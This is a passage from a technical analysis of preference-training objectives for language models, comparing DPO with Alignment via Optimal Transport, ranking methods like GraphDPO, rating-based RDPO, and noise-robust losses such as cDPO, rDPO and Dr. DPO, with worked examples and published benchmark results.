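One set of rewards, X, dominates another, Y, if X is at least as high as Y at every quantile, such as the median and the 10th percentile. Equivalently, F_X(r) ≤ F_Y(r) for every r, where F(r) is the share of a set's rewards at or below r. If the sets are the same size, we can check this by sorting each from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position.

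Suppose a batch contains four preference pairs with these implicit rewards:

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The sorted chosen rewards are −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and the sorted rejected rewards are −1.0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1. The chosen reward is higher in every position, so the chosen answers dominate the rejected ones. But the model ranks the answers within pairs 1 and 4 in the wrong order.

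Dominance is a weaker goal than DPO's. The chosen answers dominate if each has a higher reward than its rejected partner, but they can also dominate when many pairs are in the wrong order. Yao and colleagues write that AOT enforces a "global preference ordering", but this ordering is between two groups of answers and doesn't guarantee that the model prefers the better answer to any particular prompt.

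### From sorted rewards to a loss

AOT turns this goal into a loss that training can reduce. The unpaired version, which doesn't need the chosen and rejected answers to share prompts, works as follows:

1. Compute the implicit reward of every chosen and every rejected answer in the batch.
2. Sort the chosen rewards from lowest to highest, and do the same with the rejected rewards.
3. Match the lowest chosen reward with the lowest rejected reward, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
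4. Apply a convex loss to each gap and take the average.

With n pairs in the batch and the logistic loss that DPO also uses, the result is

L = −(1/n) · Σₖ log σ( r⁺₍ₖ₎ − r⁻₍ₖ₎ )

where r⁺₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest chosen reward and r⁻₍ₖ₎ the k-th lowest rejected reward. To compute the gradient, training holds the matching fixed and treats each matched pair as DPO would treat a real one. It sorts again at the next step.

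Optimal transport matches one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. When the points are single numbers and the cost is a convex function of the gap, matching them in rank order always minimizes the total cost. DPO's pairing is one of the possible matchings, so AOT's loss on a batch can never be higher than DPO's. In the batch of four, the average loss is 0.58 with the original pairs and 0.53 after sorting.

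An answer's weight is the factor that multiplies its gradient. DPO gives both answers in a pair the weight σ(−margin), while AOT computes the weight from the gap between matched rewards.

| Pair | DPO weight, both answers | AOT weight, chosen answer | AOT weight, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

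DPO's weights range from 0.20 to 0.57, while AOT's range only from 0.35 to 0.48. Sorting rearranges the same eight numbers, so the average gap stays at 0.375, but the standard deviation of the gaps falls from 0.69 to 0.18.

AOT's smoothing could be useful because it reduces the influence of flipped pairs. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ordering disagrees with the label, and those include most of the flipped pairs once the model has some skill. AOT removes part of that extra weight. It has much the same effect on difficult pairs that are labelled correctly, since AOT sorts only by reward, which doesn't separate difficult pairs from flipped ones. AOT also still makes every answer labelled "chosen" more likely and every answer labelled "rejected" less likely, even in flipped pairs.

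The unpaired version of AOT has a drawback when the data come in pairs. DPO's derivation includes a term, β log Z(x), that cancels only between answers to the same prompt. Unpaired AOT leaves this term out even though it compares answers to different prompts, so part of the gap between two matched rewards may reflect the prompts rather than the quality of the answers.

Weighting the two answers separately can also add noise. If the answers to a prompt are almost identical, their gradients nearly cancel under DPO, so the label has little effect. Under unpaired AOT, with weights as different as those in pair 1, 0.07 times the gradient of the shared text would remain. Yao and colleagues recommend AOT especially for pairs whose answers differ only subtly, but if the answers differ only in wording, unpaired AOT may give noisier updates than DPO.

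### The version for paired data

Melnyk and colleagues also define a paired version, which avoids both drawbacks. For each pair it computes

t = β log [ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ] and t₀ = β log [ π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ]

so that t measures how strongly the model in training favours the chosen answer and t₀ how strongly the reference model does. It sorts the values of t and the values of t₀ separately, matches them by rank, and applies the same loss to t − t₀. Training therefore aims to make the new model's preferences for chosen answers dominate the reference model's. Each pair keeps a single weight, because both of its answers enter through t.

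The DPO margin of a pair is its t minus its t₀. If training hasn't changed the order of the pairs in a batch, paired AOT matches each pair's t with its own t₀ and is identical to DPO on that batch. How often this happens depends on how widely the reference model's preferences are spread. Take two pairs with margins of 0.9 and 0.2. If their t₀ values are 1.0 and 6.0, their t values are 1.9 and 6.2, so the order is unchanged and sorting doesn't affect the margins. If their t₀ values are 1.0 and 1.2, their t values are 1.9 and 1.4, so the order reverses and the gaps after sorting are 0.4 and 0.7.

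The log ratio inside t normally varies widely, because long answers have much lower probabilities than short ones. Melnyk and colleagues plot it on an axis from −1,000 to 1,000. At their β of 0.01, a margin of 1 changes the log ratio by 100, which is often enough to reorder pairs. At the common β of 0.1, the same margin changes it by only 10, so paired AOT may often do exactly what DPO does in a small batch.

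### Where AOT and DPO coincide

At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and every weight is one half in DPO and both versions of AOT. The gradient is then half of the chosen answers' average reward gradient minus half of the rejected answers' average. Matching doesn't change either average, so all three methods take the same first step. They stay close early in training. If the rewards in the batch of four were a tenth as large, DPO's weights would range from 0.47 to 0.51 and AOT's from 0.49 to 0.50. AOT therefore cannot reduce the gradient noise from wrong labels at the start of training, when random flips already make each step less reliable.

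AOT and DPO also coincide throughout training when the sort covers a single pair. There is only one chosen answer to match with one rejected answer, so with the logistic loss both versions of AOT reduce to the DPO loss.

This matters when training uses gradient accumulation. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the training software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. The code that Melnyk and colleagues print for TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, sorts inside the loss function and sorts only the answers passed to it. With accumulation, each sort should therefore cover only one micro-batch on one GPU. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of TRL's current documentation, fits this reading, as it advises that "larger per-GPU batch sizes help" with both versions of AOT. A run that accumulates 128 micro-batches of one pair each would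 in effect be training with DPO.

### How much a larger sort helps

The table shows, for each micro-batch size, the standard deviation of the matched gaps in unpaired AOT as a share of the standard deviation of ordinary DPO margins. These values hold when the rewards of chosen and rejected answers are independent and normally distributed with the same spread.

| Pairs in the sort | Spread of the gaps, relative to DPO |
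|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 35 | 27% |

Even with only eight pairs, sorting removes half of the spread. The real reduction is probably smaller, because two answers to the same prompt tend to have similar rewards, which leaves less for sorting to even out.

AOT's more even weights make the whole update only slightly smoother, because most of the variation between batches comes from the vectors *v*, which point in different directions for different pairs and which AOT doesn't change. If the weights are unrelated to the vectors and the vectors agree only slightly, uneven weights multiply the number of pairs needed for a reliable update by the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the batch of four, this factor is 1.13 for DPO and 1.01 for AOT, so AOT would need about 11% fewer pairs. This reduction is small compared with the effect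 of flipping 20% of the labels, which multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 2.8.

Melnyk and colleagues tested batch sizes of up to 35 pairs per GPU, the most their eight GPUs could hold. Win rates on AlpacaEval rose as the batch grew, and the logistic loss did better than two squared losses. The researchers take the improvement with batch size as support for their theory, but larger batches can improve training for reasons unrelated to sorting. The test did not include DPO, and if DPO gained as much from the same increase, sorting would not be the cause.

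They prove that, if rewards are bounded and some further conditions hold, AOT's excess violation of dominance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. They also prove that the gradient from a sorted batch approaches the gradient for the full distribution as the batch grows. The gradient from a small batch can be biased, and averaging over many small batches does not remove the bias. Both results concern how well the answers labelled "chosen" come to dominate those labelled "rejected", whether or not the labels are right.

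### What flipped labels do to the two distributions

Let F_b(r) be the share of truly better answers with a reward at or below r, and F_w(r) the same share for the worse answers. If someone flips a random fraction ε of the labels, the two labelled groups become mixtures:

F_chosen = (1 − ε) · F_b + ε · F_w

F_rejected = (1 − ε) · F_w + ε · F_b

Subtracting one from the other gives

F_rejected − F_chosen = (1 − 2ε) · (F_w − F_b)

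Flipping a fraction ε of the preference labels multiplies the gap between the two reward distributions by 1 − 2ε at every reward level. With 20% flips, 60% of the gap remains, and with 50% the distributions are indistinguishable. Flips shrink DPO's average first step by the same factor. AOT therefore doesn't remove the bias that wrong labels introduce, and a larger batch only makes the estimate of the shrunken gap more precise.

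Later in training, AOT may still handle flips better than DPO. Suppose that every better answer has a reward of m/2 and every worse answer −m/2, and that the batch is large. Flipping puts some worse answers at the bottom of the chosen list, where AOT matches them with worse answers from the rejected list. It also puts some better answers at the top of the rejected list, where AOT matches them with better answers from the chosen list. The gradients within each of these matches cancel if all the better answers share one gradient and all the worse answers share another. In the remaining fraction of matches, 1 − 2ε, better answers are paired with worse ones, so the average push on the margin is (1 − 2ε) · σ(−m). For DPO, it is σ(−m) − ε. The table compares the two methods when 20% of the labels are flipped.

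| Margin under the correct label | DPO, average push | Unpaired AOT, average push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| 1.39 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 2 | −0.08 | +0.07 |

Under DPO, the flipped pairs gain weight as the margin grows and eventually halt its growth, whereas under AOT they slow learning but never stop it. This is the best theoretical argument that AOT resists random flips, but it concerns margins that have already grown large. The drawback is that the growing weight of contradictory labels also stops DPO from becoming overconfident when judges really do disagree, while in this example nothing stops AOT's margins from growing.

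The example also assumes that rewards separate better answers from worse ones across all prompts. In real batches, the rewards of better and worse answers overlap, so AOT can't separate the flipped answers as cleanly. It can't prevent memorisation either, because each wrongly chosen answer still gets its own upward push. At a margin of 2, the weight of that push is 0.50 in the example, compared with 0.88 under DPO, so memorisation would probably be slower. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it would apply equally to a large model.

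### The experiment on a half-billion-parameter model

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes through the data, with a batch size of 8 and gradient accumulation. They do not name the preference dataset. Each model then answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

The comparison included several objectives besides DPO and AOT. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's, treating each separately. "Hinge" versions stop adjusting a reward or margin once it passes a threshold. EXO compares the two answers in a pair. Yao and colleagues designed three of the methods: APO-hinge-zero, APO-hinge-Softplus and Margin-sigmoid.

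| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| APO-hinge-zero | 17.07% | 36.02% |
| No preference training | 16.39% | 32.92% |
| DPO-hinge | 16.37% | 34.60% |
| APO | 15.68% | 34.02% |
| DPO | 15.02% | 34.41% |
| AOT | 14.96% | 35.92% |
| Margin-sigmoid | 13.91% | 31.11% |
| EXO | 13.15% | 31.22% |
| APO-hinge-Softplus | 12.67% | 34.10% |

AOT's raw win rate was 1.5 percentage points higher than DPO's, a difference of about 12 prompts out of 805. The reported standard deviation was about 1.7 points for each model. If the two results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so AOT's lead is about 0.6 standard errors. Both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might reduce this uncertainty somewhat.

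The reported standard deviation probably leaves out chance differences between training runs, because it closely matches the standard error from the choice of prompts alone, which is 1.7 points for a win rate of 35% on 805 prompts. In Melnyk and colleagues' four repeated runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.35 points.

AOT's small lead over DPO disappears after correcting for length. AOT scored 14.96% and DPO 15.02%, both below the 16.39% of the model before preference training. AOT had raised the raw win rate by three points, so longer answers may account for much of that gain. APO-hinge-zero, which doesn't compare distributions, did as well as AOT on the raw measure and better on the corrected one.

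On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with only ten in each of eight categories, AOT did best in writing and was strong in science and the humanities, but did worse in extraction and coding. Yao and colleagues call AOT the leading method for small models based on its combined results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

Yao and colleagues reported no measurements of the gradients, so their results don't show whether AOT smoothed training. They write that AOT gathers signals "across the entire data distribution", but if the sort works on micro-batches, it covered at most eight pairs at a time. If the stated batch of eight was split for accumulation, the sort covered even fewer.

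It is also unclear which version of AOT they used. Their description, in which chosen answers dominate rejected ones, fits the unpaired version. Their formula combines the two versions, comparing chosen answers under the trained model with rejected answers under the reference model. If they used the paired version with a β of 0.1, many batches may have produced a gradient identical to DPO's.

AOT and DPO may have been close in any case, as a remark about another of their objectives suggests. With the hinge loss and a β of 0.1, the log ratios between the trained and reference models "rarely surpassed the predefined margin", even late in training, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity. With β at 1 or more, most of the gradient disappeared within a few steps, so log ratios must have passed 1 quickly. If the margin at a β of 0.1 was a log ratio of 10, typical implicit rewards would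 have been between about 0.1 and 1. AOT and DPO give almost the same updates when rewards are near 0.1, and differ about as much as in the batch of four when rewards are near 1.

This inference comes from a remark about a different loss and depends on how one reads the formula. As printed, the hinge loss applies β twice, which would put the threshold at a log ratio of 100 and allow much larger rewards. Elsewhere in the paper, the reward does not include β, and the threshold is 10. A plot of the margins during the AOT and DPO runs would resolve the question.

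### AOT and DPO in larger models

If AOT works by making up for limited capacity, its advantage should shrink in larger models. Melnyk and colleagues trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using LoRA and a β of 0.01. The table gives the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Paired AOT | Unpaired AOT |
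|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | 28.8% | 36.8% | 44.3% | 48.4% |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 17.9% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Starling-7B | 14.3% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4% | 33.1% | 33.6% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.6% | 28.8% | 32.8% | 34.3% |

Unpaired AOT beat DPO on all five models, by 2.7 to 11.6 points. All of these leads are larger than the 1.5 points Yao and colleagues found on a model with half a billion parameters. The two experiments used different judges, opponents and training settings, so this doesn't show that AOT helps large models more. But it also gives no reason to think the benefit is limited to small models.

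The size of unpaired AOT's lead over DPO depends on the judge. When GPT-4 judged the Merlinite models, unpaired AOT scored 31.3% and DPO 27.4%, a lead of 3.9 points instead of 11.6. Differences on other tests were small. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, for example, unpaired AOT scored 51.8% and DPO 52.0%. On the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, a Merlinite model trained with AOT had a length-controlled win rate of 31.7%, slightly above its raw rate of 29.9%, which means that long answers do not explain its score. Melnyk and colleagues give no length-controlled figure for DPO.

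For Merlinite, they also repeated training and evaluation four times with different seeds. The comparison included IPO and KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs.

| Method | Mean win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired AOT | 48.1% | 0.35 |
| Paired AOT | 46.8% | 1.48 |
| IPO | 45.7% | 1.56 |
| DPO | 39.2% | 2.35 |
| KTO | 33.8% | 1.23 |

Chance is unlikely to explain AOT's lead over DPO here, since even the paired version is more than five standard errors ahead. Unpaired AOT also varied very little between runs, as we would expect if sorting made training steadier. However, four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and paired AOT varied more than KTO. The standard deviations also describe final scores, which can be stable even when individual updates are noisy.

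IPO's result weakens the case for training on distributions, because IPO, like DPO, works pair by pair. It scored 6.5 points above DPO and came within 1.1 points of paired AOT, a gap of about one standard error. On this model, IPO therefore achieved most of AOT's advantage over DPO without any sorting.

An independent comparison found a much smaller advantage. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 9,000 examples. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. Their method, OTPO, also uses optimal transport, but it matches words between the two answers in a pair instead of comparing answers across prompts.

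| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 22.92% | 22.57% |
| DPO | 27.91% | 27.45% |
| AOT | 28.55% | 27.83% |
| OTPO | 29.64% | 29.54% |

AOT led DPO by 0.6 points with the length correction and 0.4 without it. A win rate near 28% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable here. AOT tied for sixth place among 16 trained methods, and two variants of DPO that allow for wrong labels scored about the same, at 28.6% and 28.7%. Li and colleagues chose β and the other general settings by tuning DPO, which may have put AOT at a disadvantage. They used 128 pairs per update on four GPUs, so a sort on each GPU would have covered at most 32 pairs. They also trained two models with about three billion parameters but did not test AOT on them.

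IPO, which had nearly matched paired AOT on Merlinite, had the lowest length-controlled win rate of the 16 methods, at 25.0%. The order of DPO and IPO reversed between two models of similar size, so a single comparison on a half-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of which objective suits small models.

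## Full rankings, ratings and corrections for label noise

The "global preference ordering" that Yao and colleagues attribute to AOT covers many prompts, whereas a full ranking orders several answers to one prompt. Such a ranking contains several comparisons, some of which can contradict a wrong one. Other methods still train on pairs but use ratings to measure how clear each preference is, or change the loss to allow for wrong labels.

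### Ranking several answers to one prompt

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from two answers to K. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a judge picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If the answers have implicit rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_K, listed from best to worst, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ log [ exp(rⱼ) / (exp(rⱼ) + exp(rⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)) ]

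With two answers, this is the DPO loss. All the answers share a prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels as it does there.

A strict ranking has to put every answer above or below every other, even when two are equally good. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, proposed Graph Direct Preference Optimization (GraphDPO) to avoid this. The method puts answers with the same score into one group and compares each answer only with those in lower groups. For an answer i that has others below it, the loss is

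ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)) ]

where the sum covers only the answers in lower groups. GraphDPO averages these losses over the prompt.

One of the paper's examples has eight programs written for the same task. Two pass all the tests, three pass 60% and three pass none. Of the 28 possible comparisons, GraphDPO uses the 21 between groups and drops the seven within them. A strict ranking would have to order those seven pairs arbitrarily, which amounts to giving each a random label.

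Liu, Sun and colleagues tested the method on two four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a program checked them. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and APPS (programming tasks). PRO and LiPO are earlier methods that use strict rankings, and DPO trained on the best and worst of the eight answers.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
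|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

The standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so GraphDPO's lead is probably real. But the scores came from automatic checks, and the researchers did not test noisy human preferences. They suggest giving uncertain comparisons a fractional weight, but leave that for future work.

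They also argue that the loss dampens noise, because an answer with a low implicit reward receives an exponentially smaller downward push. This does not protect against wrong labels, because a good answer wrongly placed in the bottom group will often have a high implicit reward and so receive one of the largest downward pushes.

### One reversed comparison among four answers

Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D, and a dataset contains all six comparisons between them, one of which is mislabeled. If training can adjust each answer's reward freely, the effect of the other five comparisons on the error depends on which comparison is mislabeled.

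| Reversed comparison | What the six labels imply | Effect of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (A–B, B–C or C–D) | A consistent ranking with two answers swapped | None; the model learns the wrong order |
| Two places apart (A–C or B–D) | A cycle of three answers | Those three answers tie |
| First and last (A–D) | A cycle of all four answers | A ranks above D again, but A ties with B, and C with D |

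In the last case, A and B each win two of their three comparisons, and C and D each win one. The best fit therefore gives A and B the same reward and puts both above C and D by a gap g. The model's expected number of wins for A is ½ against B plus σ(g) against each of C and D. Setting this equal to A's two wins gives σ(g) = ¾, so g = ln 3, or about 1.10. Training on the reversed A–D pair alone would have pushed D above A without limit.

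Careful judges seldom make the errors that the other comparisons would reveal. If neighbouring answers are one point apart under the Bradley-Terry model, judges reverse neighbours 27% of the time and the A–D pair only 5%. About three quarters of the expected reversals are then between neighbours, and these cannot be corrected using the other five comparisons.

The correction doesn't require a ranking loss either, since the calculation used ordinary DPO on six pairs. Plackett-Luce cannot use the contradictory labels until someone turns them into a single ranking. GraphDPO could use the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, and all four of its remaining comparisons would be correct.

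Rankings can also make an error harder to detect. Many rankings come from a reward model that scores each answer separately. If the model scores the worst answer, D, too high and places it first, D's comparisons with A, B and C are all reversed, but the ranking D, A, B, C contains no contradiction that would reveal the error.

### Ratings and the SmolLM2 experiments

A label shows which answer won but not by how much. The share of labels that favour the better answer is also a poor guide to large differences. A four-point lead produces a share of 98.2% and a six-point lead produces 99.8%, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. A rating for each answer could show the difference directly.

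Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use the rating gap Δ, the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected one's. Their main method, RDPO, changes the DPO loss to

L = −log σ( m − (β/β₁) · Δ )

where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, a pair with a rating gap of 3 starts with a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5. If the ratings contradict the label by 3 points, the weight starts at 0.05, so the pair has little effect. A pair with equal ratings keeps its usual weight of 0.5, so RDPO gives close pairs less weight than clear ones but does not drop them.

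Another of their methods, ML-RDPO, adds the penalty (Δ − m)² / 2V to the DPO loss, where V is the assumed variance of the rating gap. They set V to 0.01 for models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the ratings almost completely determine the margin. Flipping the label without changing the ratings changes the best margin by only 0.01.

Viano and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong ratings by swapping the ratings of the two answers in 10% or 30% of the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. With β₁ at 1/40, RDPO's performance fell quickly as the share of pairs with swapped ratings rose, but with β₁ at 1/10 it hardly changed. They left the preference labels unchanged, so the test measured resistance to wrong ratings, not to flipped labels.

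In the same paper, Viano and colleagues also tested SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. RDPO's answers beat those of the starting model more than 90% of the time at all three sizes, and the researchers report that ratings helped more here than in the larger models. At 135 million parameters, two other methods that use ratings did better than RDPO. The three methods were comparable at 360 million, and RDPO was clearly best at 1.7 billion. ML-RDPO was weaker than RDPO but always beat DPO.

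These are some of the few published comparisons of preference objectives on models this small, but they have three weaknesses as evidence about noise:

- The SmolLM2 models had only been pre-trained, whereas the larger models had already learned to follow instructions. A pre-trained model is easy to beat, so more of the gain may come from learning to answer at all.
- For each method, the researchers reported the training epoch with the highest win rate against the starting model. They also re-tuned the rival methods, because settings that worked for larger models often failed on small ones.
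- They did not corrupt any labels or ratings in these runs.

The best β₁ for the 1.7B model was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for the larger models. Viano and colleagues suggest that model size affects how much training should rely on ratings, which their theory does not explain. The low value also makes training increase margins much more strongly. If β was still 0.1, a pair with a rating gap of 1 keeps nearly its full weight until its margin approaches 20, whereas in DPO the weight drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2. Requiring a large margin on every pair would have a similar effect without any ratings, so the small model may have benefited from the stronger push towards large margins and not from information about which preferences were clear.

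### Correcting the loss for random flips

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability ε. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss, −log σ(m). Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set out both:

cDPO: (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

rDPO: [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The cDPO and rDPO losses differ only in the minus sign and the division, but their effects are nearly opposite. cDPO is a form of label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certain. It subtracts ε from a pair's weight in the gradient, so with ε at 0.2, training stops widening the pair's margin at 1.39. rDPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the weight, which strengthens the update from every pair, including the flipped ones.

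A small example shows why rDPO works on average. If a pair has a margin of 1 under the correct label and ε is 0.2, the DPO loss is 0.313 for the correct label and 1.313 for the flipped one.

| Label | Probability | DPO loss | rDPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.313 | −0.020 |
| Flipped | 0.2 | 1.313 | 1.647 |
| Average | | 0.513 | 0.313 |

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss for the clean label. Flips therefore cause no bias, but the difference between the steps for the two possible labels grows from v to v / (1 − 2ε), or 1.67v with 20% flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is the earlier factor of 2.8.

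The assumed flip rate has to be close to the true one. In the earlier example, where careful judges prefer the better answer 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped, the best margin with clean labels was 2.20.

| Assumed flip rate | Best margin, cDPO | Best margin, rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.39 | No limit |

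If the assumed flip rate is too low, rDPO removes only part of the bias. If the assumed rate is more than about six percentage points too high, the margin grows without limit. cDPO shrinks the margin further at any assumed rate, which makes the model more cautious but doesn't correct the bias from flipped labels.

cDPO has an advantage when each pair appears only once. With ε at 0.2, its loss on each pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so a model that can fit every pair separately gains nothing from a larger margin, even on a flipped pair. rDPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and its gradient weight never drops below 0.33, so it encourages memorisation of flipped labels more strongly than ordinary DPO does.

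Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2-large (about 0.8 billion parameters) to write positive film reviews from preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The test favoured rDPO because the noise was exactly the kind it assumes.

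### Giving less weight to suspect pairs

Dr. DPO, the noise-resistant loss that Wu and colleagues proposed, doesn't require a flip rate. It multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(m)^(1/β′) divided by its batch average, so a pair loses influence when the model gives a much higher preference probability to the response labeled as worse.

At the default β′ of 1, a pair with a margin of −2 gets the same push as one with a margin of 2, whereas DPO pushes the first about seven times as hard. At a β′ of 0.5, the first pair gets only about a seventh as much push as the second. The method assumes that labels the model contradicts are probably wrong. If many of these labels are correct but belong to difficult pairs, the method reduces the influence of the examples from which the model could learn most.

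The table compares the average push on the margin when 20% of the labels are flipped. In this comparison, all pairs have the same v and the same margin under the correct label, and cDPO and rDPO use the true flip rate. AOT's figures come from the earlier example with two reward levels.

| Margin under the correct label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Unpaired AOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
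| 1 | +0.07 | −0.05 | +0.27 | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.20 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Dr. DPO and AOT behave almost identically here, and both reduce to DPO when the calculation covers a single pair. Unlike AOT, Dr. DPO does not compare answers to different prompts.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia-2.8B, using Anthropic-HH with and without added flips.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
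|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

cDPO did not improve accuracy noticeably, as one would expect from a loss that shrinks margins without changing their sign. Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at both noise rates, but most of its 3.6-point lead over DPO with 40% flips was already there without them. Its win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, which better handling of noise cannot explain. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for part of the rise.

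DPO-PRO takes a different approach, penalising overconfidence on pairs whose preference is uncertain. It starts from an estimated probability q that the chosen answer is better, and trains for the worst case among nearby probabilities. If q could be wrong by up to δ in either direction, the worst-case loss is

q · ℓ(m) + (1 − q) · ℓ(−m) + δ · |m|

The last term is the penalty, which grows with the size of the margin. With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, it lowers the best margin from 2.20 to 1.39. With q = 0.6 and the same δ, the best margin is zero, so the model learns to treat the two answers as equal. DPO-PRO doesn't assume a single flip rate, but it needs a reasonable q for each pair. If q is wrong by more than δ, some of the bias remains, and if δ is too large, the penalty erases real preferences.

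### Keeping ambiguous pairs but changing how to train on them

MixDPO and ComPO keep pairs whose answers are too close for DPO and train on them with a different method. MixDPO uses supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns to imitate the chosen answer and is no longer trained to make the rejected one less likely. If both answers are good, imitating either is useful, so an arbitrary label does little harm.

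Supervised fine-tuning still depends on the label. A supervised step follows ∇log π(y⁺|x), and flipping the label replaces this with ∇log π(y⁻|x). These steps differ by v/β, which points in the same direction as the harm from a flip in DPO. If the label is wrong and one answer is clearly worse, the model learns to imitate the worse answer. Supervised fine-tuning therefore helps more with ambiguous pairs than with flipped ones.

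ComPO addresses DPO's tendency to make both answers less likely. For close pairs, it tries small random changes to the model's parameters and checks which ones make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then updates the parameters in a direction based on those checks. This may prevent the chosen answer from losing probability, but ComPO assumes the label is correct, so a flipped pair still trains the model toward the wrong preference.

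### Whether a global ordering is needed

GraphDPO's results are the best evidence here for training on a full ranking, but most of its advantage seems to come from dropping ties. PRO, which ranks all eight answers strictly, scored 1.8 points above DPO on GSM8K, 0.4 points below it on MATH-500 and 0.5 points above it on APPS. GraphDPO beat PRO by 3.6, 5.1 and 4.1 points on the same three benchmarks.

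A smaller experiment on GSM8K supports this reading. With only two answers per prompt, each ranking is a single pair, and GraphDPO is the same as DPO with ties left out. It still scored 88.8%, compared with 86.7% for PRO. This 2.1-point gap is more than half of the 3.7-point gap with eight answers. Liu, Sun and colleagues ran this comparison with a single seed.

Ties must have been common, because the starting model solved 81% of the GSM8K test problems. If it had had that same chance of solving every training problem, two answers to the same problem would have been both right or both wrong 69% of the time, and differences in difficulty would raise that share. PRO has to rank tied answers arbitrarily. Adding answers makes it more likely that a prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer, which could explain why GraphDPO improved with more answers.

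On GSM8K and MATH-500, answers are only right or wrong, so GraphDPO could only learn to rank right answers above wrong ones. APPS allows more score levels, but the starting model's eight answers fell into three or more levels on only 18% of the prompts tested. GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 36 points on prompts with at least four levels, and by 17 points on those with fewer than three. This comparison cannot show that learning a finer order caused the larger gain, because it has no DPO baseline and the prompts with fewer than three levels include many on which all eight answers got the same score.

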